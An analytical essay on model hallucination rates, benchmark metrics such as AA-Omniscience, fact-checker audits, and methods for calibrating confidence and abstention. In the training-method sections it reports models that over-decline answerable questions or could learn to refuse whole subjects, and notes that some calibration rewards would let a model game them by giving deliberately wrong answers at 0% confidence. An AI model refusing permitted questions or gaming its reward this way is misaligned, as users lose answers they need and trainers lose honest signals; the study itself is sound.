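Patel proposed a test to Amodei in which Patel would work with an AI video editor for six months and then see whether he still preferred a human editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed that AI would pass in one to three years. The test is good because it covers taste as well as facts, but a pass would settle the dispute only if people knew how the AI had managed it. If the AI had relied on notes and a long context while its weights stayed fixed, Sutton would have to explain why the missing kind of learning had made no difference. Lambert's prediction would look wrong if every system that passed had changed its weights.

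Users' impressions would not be enough to settle the dispute. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced programmers felt that AI tools made them more productive, although their output had dropped by about 20%. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. The tools have improved a great deal since that study, but its findings are still a reason to measure results directly.

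For factual knowledge, a more direct experiment would give two copies of one model access to the same news for a year. One copy would keep its weights fixed and use search and notes, while the other would also update its weights, at the same total cost. Researchers would test both on facts that had changed and facts that had not, because an update that teaches the new chancellor's name is of little use if it damages the model's knowledge of previous chancellors. If the fixed copy made no more errors in the twelfth month than in the first, fixed weights would matter little for keeping facts current. If it fell further behind the updated copy every month, the result would support Sutton.

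The most informative questions would give no hint that a fact has changed. Asking who the chancellor is gives the model an obvious reason to search, but a model asked to summarize Germany's position on a treaty has no such prompt and may write the whole summary on the assumption that Scholz is still in office. A frozen model can avoid this only by checking facts that nobody asked about. It might be able to choose which ones to check by using the signal that Elbadry and colleagues found, if that signal also exists in much larger models and works on long answers, neither of which they tested.

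## How often current models state falsehoods

Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge. This was the best net score of any model in late 2026. A year earlier, GPT-5 got about half the questions wrong on an easier version of the test. Errors are falling, at least on tests like this one. But the questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so these error rates don't measure how often chatbots mislead their users.

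### Testing what the weights hold

SimpleQA is a closed-book test, meaning that the model answers short factual questions without a search engine or documents. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 of its questions, after removing near-duplicates and correcting faulty answers. Such cleaning matters more as models improve. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on 3% of them.

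The first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests professional knowledge with 6,000 questions that an automated agent wrote from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. Another language model grades the answers, marking 25 as partly right, 28.0 as wrong, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

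The researchers tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard, which raises the error rate. The instructions probably lower it, because they tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. People rarely give a chatbot such instructions.

The test barely measures whether a model's answers are out of date. Fewer than 2% of the original questions had answers that first became available in 2025, so a model could score very well and still name Olaf Scholz as German chancellor.

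The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false. Jackson and colleagues define it as

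$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Here $i$ is the number of wrong answers, $p$ the number of partly right answers and $a$ the number of abstentions. The formula leaves out right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right.

Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 70%. The 70% applies only to the other 32 questions, so the model answered about 22 of them wrongly. Someone who took the rate to mean that 70% of its answers were false would overestimate its errors about threefold.

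The table compares seven models. The first two rows use results from Jackson and colleagues, and the others use results Artificial Analysis published in 2026. The shares of wrong answers follow from each model's accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its net score.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly right or declined (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
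| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable's is 73%. Haiku's rate is lower because there were far more questions it didn't answer correctly, and it declined to answer most of them. Someone choosing between the two by hallucination rate would pick Haiku, even though it gave a quarter as many right answers and only slightly fewer wrong ones.

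The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the test's questions, all of which it now declines. It would get 80% right and still 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis also uses this rate in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models that combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% in the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. The extra right answers would therefore lower the points Fable 5.2 earns from this test from 10.04 to 10.00.

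If a tester removes ten questions that the 68% model got right, its accuracy falls to 64% and its share of wrong answers rises to about 25%, but its hallucination rate stays at 70%. The hallucination rate is therefore a fair way to track a model's tendency to guess when the questions change, while the share of all questions answered wrongly is a better guide to how many errors a user would see.

### Whether errors are falling

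When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models got more questions right than wrong. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, with 36% right and about 31% wrong. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 44.

In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits saturated ones, which nearly all leading models answered correctly. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. But Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder set, 23 points above September's best score on the easier one. The real improvement is larger than 23 points unless the revision happened to suit this model. Newer events in the training data can't explain the improvement, since Fable 5.2 has the same knowledge cutoff as Fable 5.1.

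Memorised test questions are also unlikely to explain the high scores in general. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score between the two sets was only 0.2 points.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, at the highest effort settings, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Because Astra also had fewer questions left to get wrong, the share of all questions it answered wrongly must have been at least 44% lower than Sol's.

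Some newer models, however, give slightly more wrong answers than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but its share of wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 points because it had a higher hallucination rate. The overall change is the same as if Fable 5.1 had answered another 3.6% of the questions and got half of them right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar pattern on Anthropic's own closed-book test.

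The most consistent change is that models now give more right answers for the same number of errors. In 2025, Haiku got 22% of questions wrong and only 16% right. In 2026, Fable 5 also got 22% wrong, but it got 65% right.

These scores describe products at their most expensive settings, which many people don't use, and some reflect the answers of more than one model. Anthropic's safety filters, for example, pass some questions sent to Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which received 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Customers get the same combination, so the score is a fair measure of the product but a less exact measure of Fable 5's own knowledge.

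### Whether models that know more decline better

A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at, but it may still guess just as often on those, and several models have done so. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place in late 2025 because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it was no more likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

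Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed in the opposite way: it nearly halved the errors without recalling more. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, which implies that it got about 40% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. This is the clearest evidence that how much a model knows and how often it declines to answer can change separately.

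Jackson and colleagues also found that, across companies, models with high general intelligence scores did not reliably hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from spring 2026 ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, although the model got 37% of the questions wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored higher overall than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when it was unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

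More knowledge may even make it harder for a model to decline when it should. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, apparently because it recognised his name. A model trained on more text will recognise more names, and may therefore have more chances to answer when it recognises a name but lacks the relevant facts. No one has shown that this explains the AA-Omniscience results, though.

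The newest Gemini models are by far the most cautious of the large models. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have hallucination rates of 4% on version 1.1, so each got at most 4% of all questions wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Their caution also leads to fewer right answers. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so they got at most about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2.

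The better choice between these models depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 does better. With a penalty of nine, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than a program that always declined to answer. Gemini 4 would stay above zero if it got at least 27% of the questions right, which its predecessors easily did on the older version.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can tell which questions it can answer. After the two Gemini models, the next lowest rate is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion weights. On the older version, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that can answer few of the questions can get a low rate by declining nearly all of them. A large model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, as Gemini 4 seems to do.

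### What OpenAI reports about real conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The test measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The difference was largest at the settings where the models respond fastest and reason least.

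OpenAI chose conversations where models are especially prone to hallucinate, so it expects the rates in ordinary use to be much lower than these.

The choice of conversations can also distort the comparison between models. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, but on different ones, the newer model will look far better in a test that uses only the questions the older model got wrong, and the reverse selection would favor the older model. Astra may have had this advantage over Sol if users reported many of the errors while talking to Sol. The effect is probably strongest for repeated errors, because a new model can make a different error in place of the reported one.

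Users also report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday and gets the wrong date will usually believe it, so complaints will include few of the most misleading errors.

The published numbers have also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement from 3 September. The announcement gave hallucination rates on an internal test, presumably the one in the system card.

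| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early afternoon, 3 September | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Late afternoon, 3 September | 2.0 | 9.4 |
| 4 September | 4.2 | 12.2 |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and how the company runs the test. That variation is small compared with a score of 60%, but about as large as a rate of 4.2%. Astra did better than Sol in every version, so the improvement is believable. Its size is less certain, because Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times in the second.

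Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of a change is due to chance. If the test had 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would mean 21 errors, and chance alone could easily have produced 13 or 30.

### What fact-checkers found

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, independently tests chatbots. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that chatbots made dozens of major errors in a trial earlier in 2026, when the charity asked them to assess false claims circulating online. Several gave false information about fake content, some even after Full Fact had published an article about it. Full Fact had previously found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, described a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

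Misleading pictures and fresh rumours are unusually difficult material, so the charity then designed a broader test. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff spent ten weeks putting the same questions to leading models every day. They marked the responses to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

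- whether the claims were accurate
- whether the chatbot cited good sources and expressed uncertainty
- whether the information was current
- whether the chatbot gave the same answer from day to day and when asked in different words
- whether it treated civic questions in a balanced way and avoided spreading misinformation

Full Fact called the results "mixed". The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated figures as current or did not account for policy changes. Several also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. One model failed to give a coherent answer.

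AA-Omniscience would miss most of these faults. Its questions have a single short answer and rarely concern recent changes, while someone asking about a benefit needs this year's amount for the nation they live in. An answer that is correct for England but doesn't mention Scotland may mislead a reader in Scotland even if every sentence is true.

Jackson and colleagues repeated their test daily, running several models ten times, and found that the net score barely changed. This stability is reassuring for ranking models, but with thousands of questions a model can change many individual answers without changing its total, because the gains and losses cancel out. A person who asks a question once gets only one of those answers. The Open Data Institute in London found that language models were very inconsistent when answering questions about British public services.

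However, 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, since each makes up 4.5% of the test. Asking all of them once a day for ten weeks produces about 1,500 responses from each model, but a chatbot that gives the same outdated figure every day adds 70 errors to the count while revealing only one gap in its knowledge. The audit is better evidence of the kinds of error that persist than of how common they are.

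Audits also disagree because they test different things. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *Introducing NewsBench*, from the company Forum AI, found at least one factual error in about 30% of responses about the news. Error rates also depend on whether an audit counts responses or individual claims. If a response makes 20 separate claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, the response has about a 33% chance of containing an error. A rate of 30% per response could therefore mean that only about one claim in fifty is false.

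### Measurements that would settle it

To find out how often chatbots mislead people, researchers would need a random sample of factual questions from real use, taken with users' permission, rather than a sample of complaints. Independent checkers would mark each claim as right, wrong or out of date without knowing which model made it, and would record how serious each error was. They would also record when a model declined to answer, including cases where the user needed an answer and the model could have given a correct one.

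If two models are wrong in 4% and 3% of their answers, a study needs about 5,300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both models the same questions can reduce this number. To allow comparisons between new and old models, developers would also have to keep the old ones available so that researchers could run them again whenever the questions changed.

Comparing two models' hallucination rates doesn't show whether the newer one is better at admitting ignorance, because each rate covers a different set of questions. Researchers could instead make both models answer every question and keep only those that both got wrong. They could then ask these again and allow the models to decline. If the newer model declined more of them than the older one, that would suggest it had become better at admitting ignorance. Researchers would also need to check that it didn't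 decline more of the questions it could answer, since a model that had become more likely to decline any question would produce the same result.

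## Whether models can learn to say how sure they are

A chatbot asked for a birthday it hasn't learned could give its best guess and add that the guess is almost certainly wrong. This would be more useful than inventing a date or declining to answer. Some researchers try to get such warnings by asking a model for its confidence or by comparing several of its answers, while others train the model to give them. Training works well on the kinds of question the model was trained on, but less well on others. Even a well-trained model can express high confidence in a fact that has changed, and users may ignore its warnings.

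### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage next to its answer. This works with any chatbot, because it needs no access to the weights or to the probabilities the model computes. But the model produces the percentage in the same way as any other text, and training that rewards only right answers does nothing to make the percentage accurate.

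Leading models differ greatly in how accurate these percentages are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. It rarely expressed doubt, but its doubt was informative when it did. On five questions whose evidence was buried, it stated 60% to 89% confidence and got only one right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of percentages and was better calibrated, though it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

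*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst (0.367). Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester, but one person's result doesn't show how models compare with people in general.

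Models can also be very poor at predicting whether they will solve a hard problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. Its forecasts gave an average 62% chance of settling each conjecture, but it settled only nine, or about 10%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Forecasting 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

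### Comparing several answers

A model that makes up a date may make up a different one when asked again. Kalai and colleagues therefore had models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. A more refined method, semantic entropy, measures how much several answers differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

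Suppose a model answers a question about Kalai's birthday five times, with "3 July", "July 3rd", "He was born on 3 July", "15 June" and "June 15". A program that compared only the wording would count five different answers. To compare meanings instead, a second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This gives one group of three answers and one of two. In the simplest version, the entropy is

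$$H = -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67$$

If a chatbot answers the same question five times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero when they all agree and about 1.61 when they all have different meanings. A developer can choose a level above which the chatbot declines to answer or adds a warning.

This method can catch answers that a model makes up on the spot, but not errors the model repeats every time. If all five answers name Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all five were correct. The same is true of a misconception the model learned from thousands of web pages. The method also takes more computation, because the model has to write five answers to each question and another model has to compare them.

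### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of declining to answer. In a method called R-Tuning, they give the model questions with known answers. Where the model is wrong, they replace the right answer with "I don't know", then train the model on the revised examples.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Granite 3.3, an IBM model with two billion weights, on data that included examples of declining to answer. They then used reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an amount they chose for "I don't know". On hard mathematics problems, one model trained this way declined 44% of the questions and got 21% right, while the original model got about 50% right. Jha and colleagues think the fine-tuning data contained too many examples of declining.

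Replacing a random 30% of the fine-tuning answers with "I don't know" gave better results, with 35% of questions answered correctly and 26% incorrectly. Because the replacements were random, they couldn't teach the model which questions to decline, but they probably taught it to use the phrase. Without fine-tuning, Granite declined only 0.03% of the mathematics questions, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and afterwards the model declined none.

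On multiple-choice medical questions, reinforcement learning worked without the fine-tuning step. As with penalties on tests, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model's confidence is above $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the reward for declining. The table shows the results for Granite and for Qwen 3, an open model with four billion weights.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / declined (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / declined (%) |
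|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite's refusals rose sharply because its accuracy was low to begin with. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right and 53% wrong, so answering everything earned about −0.06 points per question. Once the reward for declining was higher than that, a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would have scored highest by declining every question. Qwen started at 67.5% right, so answering everything earned 0.35 points per question, which was more than declining everything would earn even at a reward of 0.3.

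A developer therefore has to set the reward according to how much the model knows. If one reward applies to every subject, the model could learn to refuse all questions in the subjects it knows least about. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. The jump in Granite's refusals is far too large to be explained that way.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

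Instead of rewarding the model for declining, a developer can reward it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and then gave it the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer.

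Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right. If the model states 60%, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the model states 100%, it pays nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.40. In general, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right,

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

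The model's stated confidence does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

With that confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues warn that methods that reward only calibration can encourage this. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, can encourage it even if right answers earn a point. An answer 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average for correctness but loses 0.67 to the logarithmic penalty, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer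 with 0% confidence, which scores zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from some questions. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

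On six other benchmarks, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.21 with the new reward, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 with no training. This is a large improvement, but a user can't rely much on percentages that are off by an average of 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Part of the problem may be that nothing in a question about a birthday shows whether the model has learned the date, whereas a missing passage is visible in the text the model reads.

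Even on HotpotQA, where the model was well calibrated, it couldn't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the model had given the right answer the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that stated 62% for every answer would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which answers to trust.

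The reward seems to matter more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to do so reduced the gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the new reward had a gap of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning.

Training a model to state its confidence honestly can make it less accurate, although in theory it should not. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated this training on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using mathematics problems. The models' accuracy on mathematics was about 1, 2 and 7 percentage points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest drop was in a version of Llama, which scored 52.1% instead of 59.5%.

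Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalises it for being confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This raised Llama's accuracy to 56.7% and reduced the calibration gap on unfamiliar kinds of question from 0.28 to 0.19. Better rewards can therefore help, but they don't eliminate the gap on new subjects.

### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

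In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt. Their prompt asks the model for its confidence and tells it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". They tested the prompt on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 52% to 20%, and right answers fell from 45% to 36%. When Zong and colleagues made the model answer the questions it had declined, about 80% of those answers were wrong, so it was mostly right to decline them.

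Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make it far too cautious. Given this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and declined more than half of those it could have got right. Llama 3, with eight billion weights, answered 0.2%. Asking the model to state its confidence seems to limit this problem. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their own prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

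GPT-5 mini did not work out when an answer was worth the risk. Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have stopped it from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the payoff for declining from 0.4 to 40 did make it more cautious. Since a right answer still earned only 1 point, it should then have declined every question, but it answered about two-thirds of those it could get right. Other researchers have found a similar weakness when testing models with open rubrics. The payoffs seem to work as a general hint to be careful.

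A different prompt makes the model assess its knowledge before it answers. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information a question requires, rate their confidence in each item and answer only if the average rating was at least 0.9. Şenol tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. But the models had correctly answered about 69% of the declined questions when they were required to answer every question.

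### How many right answers an avoided error costs

All these methods give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. The table shows how many right answers each method lost for every error it avoided, and how many it would have lost by declining questions at random. The figures are calculated from the results of Jha, Zong and Şenol.

| Method and questions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Right answers lost per error avoided | If declining at random |
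|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.3 for declining, Qwen 3, medical questions | 67.5 → 48 | 32.5 → 10 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| I-CALM, GPT-5 mini, obscure facts | 45 → 36 | 52 → 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Şenol's prompt, 11 models, misconceptions | 87 → 79 | 13 → 9 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Şenol's prompt, 5 models, questions from web searches | 59 → 56 | 41 → 27 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Every method did much better than declining at random, so the models could partly identify which answers were likely to be wrong. A method breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the number of right answers lost per error avoided. For example, rewarding Qwen for declining improved its overall score if the penalty was more than 0.9 points.

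A prompt that helps on hard questions can remove more right answers than errors on easy ones. On the web-search questions, Şenol's prompt lost one right answer for every four or five errors it avoided. On the misconceptions, where the models were already right 87% of the time, it lost two right answers for every error avoided, and GPT-5.5 lost 3.5. That tradeoff is reasonable for a question about a drug dose but not for a trivia question.

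As models learn more facts, they will lose more right answers to caution unless they also get better at recognising their errors. Şenol's results can't show how quickly this happens, because Mistral 7B, a small model, did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the misconceptions. The test is too easy, or too familiar to the models, to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

### Confidence in outdated facts

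A model that learns to state its confidence accurately can still be very sure of an outdated answer. If the answer key lists Scholz as chancellor, the model learns from the Brier reward to give his name with high confidence. It will keep that confidence after Merz takes office, and Elbadry and colleagues found that measures of uncertainty do little to flag such changes.

A developer could train a model on questions about the period after its main training data end. The model might then learn to be less sure of who coaches a football club than of where the club plays. None of the training experiments above included this. Even if it worked, the model could only warn that the coach may have changed and could not name the new one.

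Better confidence estimates do not give a model new knowledge. When models had to answer every question, the prompts that Zong and colleagues used changed the total number of errors only slightly. The improvement came from choosing which answers to show.

### Whether users notice

An accurate warning helps only if users take it into account. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes a 2026 study in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Good writing apparently hid the errors or made up for them, though the comparison doesn't show how users respond to stated confidence.

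Researchers at Penn State found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The researchers think tools for checking an answer could restore some scepticism.

General warnings may have little effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Ignoring such a disclaimer can be sensible, because users can't tell from a warning attached to every answer which ones to doubt. Stated confidence that varies from answer to answer could help them decide.

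Some users may ignore even a reliable warning that a model is unsure. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that some users always fact-checked a chatbot's answers while others never did, and that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. For users who always check, reliable confidence estimates would mainly save time. Those who never check have the most to gain from these estimates, but may be the hardest to persuade.

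A random sample of real questions could show both how often chatbots mislead people and whether their expressed confidence is reliable. Researchers would need to count phrases such as "probably" and "I think" as expressions of confidence, because chatbots rarely give percentages unless someone asks. They should also report results separately for each subject and for facts that have changed since training, so that good calibration on easy questions doesn't hide bad calibration elsewhere. The sample need not be huge. If only 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right, checking about 85 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting the problem.

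In a second experiment, two randomly chosen groups of users could see the same answers, with the chatbot's confidence percentages visible to only one group. If the percentages are useful, the people who see them should reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. If they just trust every answer a little less, the percentages have no more effect than a general disclaimer.

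## Whether looking things up removes the limits

A chatbot with web search doesn't need the German chancellor's name in its weights, because it can find "Merz" in this morning's news. This works well for simple questions when the search engine finds a page with the answer. It works less well when the model has to combine several pages, when the pages it finds don't contain the answer, or when it doesn't search. In those cases, it still matters that the weights are months old and hold little about obscure people.

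### The case for relying on search

Search can give a model information from after its knowledge cutoff, because a web page may be only minutes old. It can also supply facts that were too rare in the training text for the model to learn. Kalai and colleagues derived a minimum error rate from facts that appear only once in the training data, but a search engine can find a fact that appears on only one page. And if Dario Amodei is right that models can get most of what they need from context, search is an easy way to add that information to the context.

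In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff was October 2023, about events from January 2024 to October 2025. On questions about a single date, such as who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025, it got 15% right from its weights alone and 93% right when it could search a collection of recent facts any number of times.

Models can also do well with misleading questions about recent events. In June 2026, Russia shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, then asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot identified the claim as false. Across 30 such questions, six chatbots did better than four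 search engines. But *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse, so having a model read the results is not enough.

Search also narrows the gap between models with a lot of stored knowledge and models with little. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 closed-book questions and on 1,884 questions they could use a search engine to answer. The table shows five of the models. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from each model's accuracy and how often it declined to answer.

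| Model | Closed-book: right (%) | Closed-book: wrong (%) | With search: right (%) | With search: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 22 | 84 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 31 | 78 | 13 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 | 55 | 73 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 16 | 68 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16 | 70 | 67 | 12 |

Accuracy across the 15 models ranged from 16% to 76% without search, but only from 60% to 84% with it. GPT-5 mini could recall very little, but with search it gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro.

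The two halves of the table use different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of search. Cheng and colleagues do give one direct comparison, on questions that take two steps. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to the drug with a certain database number. The model has to identify the drug before it can look for the date. Gemini models of the time did slightly better on these questions with search, getting 38% right compared with 30% without it.

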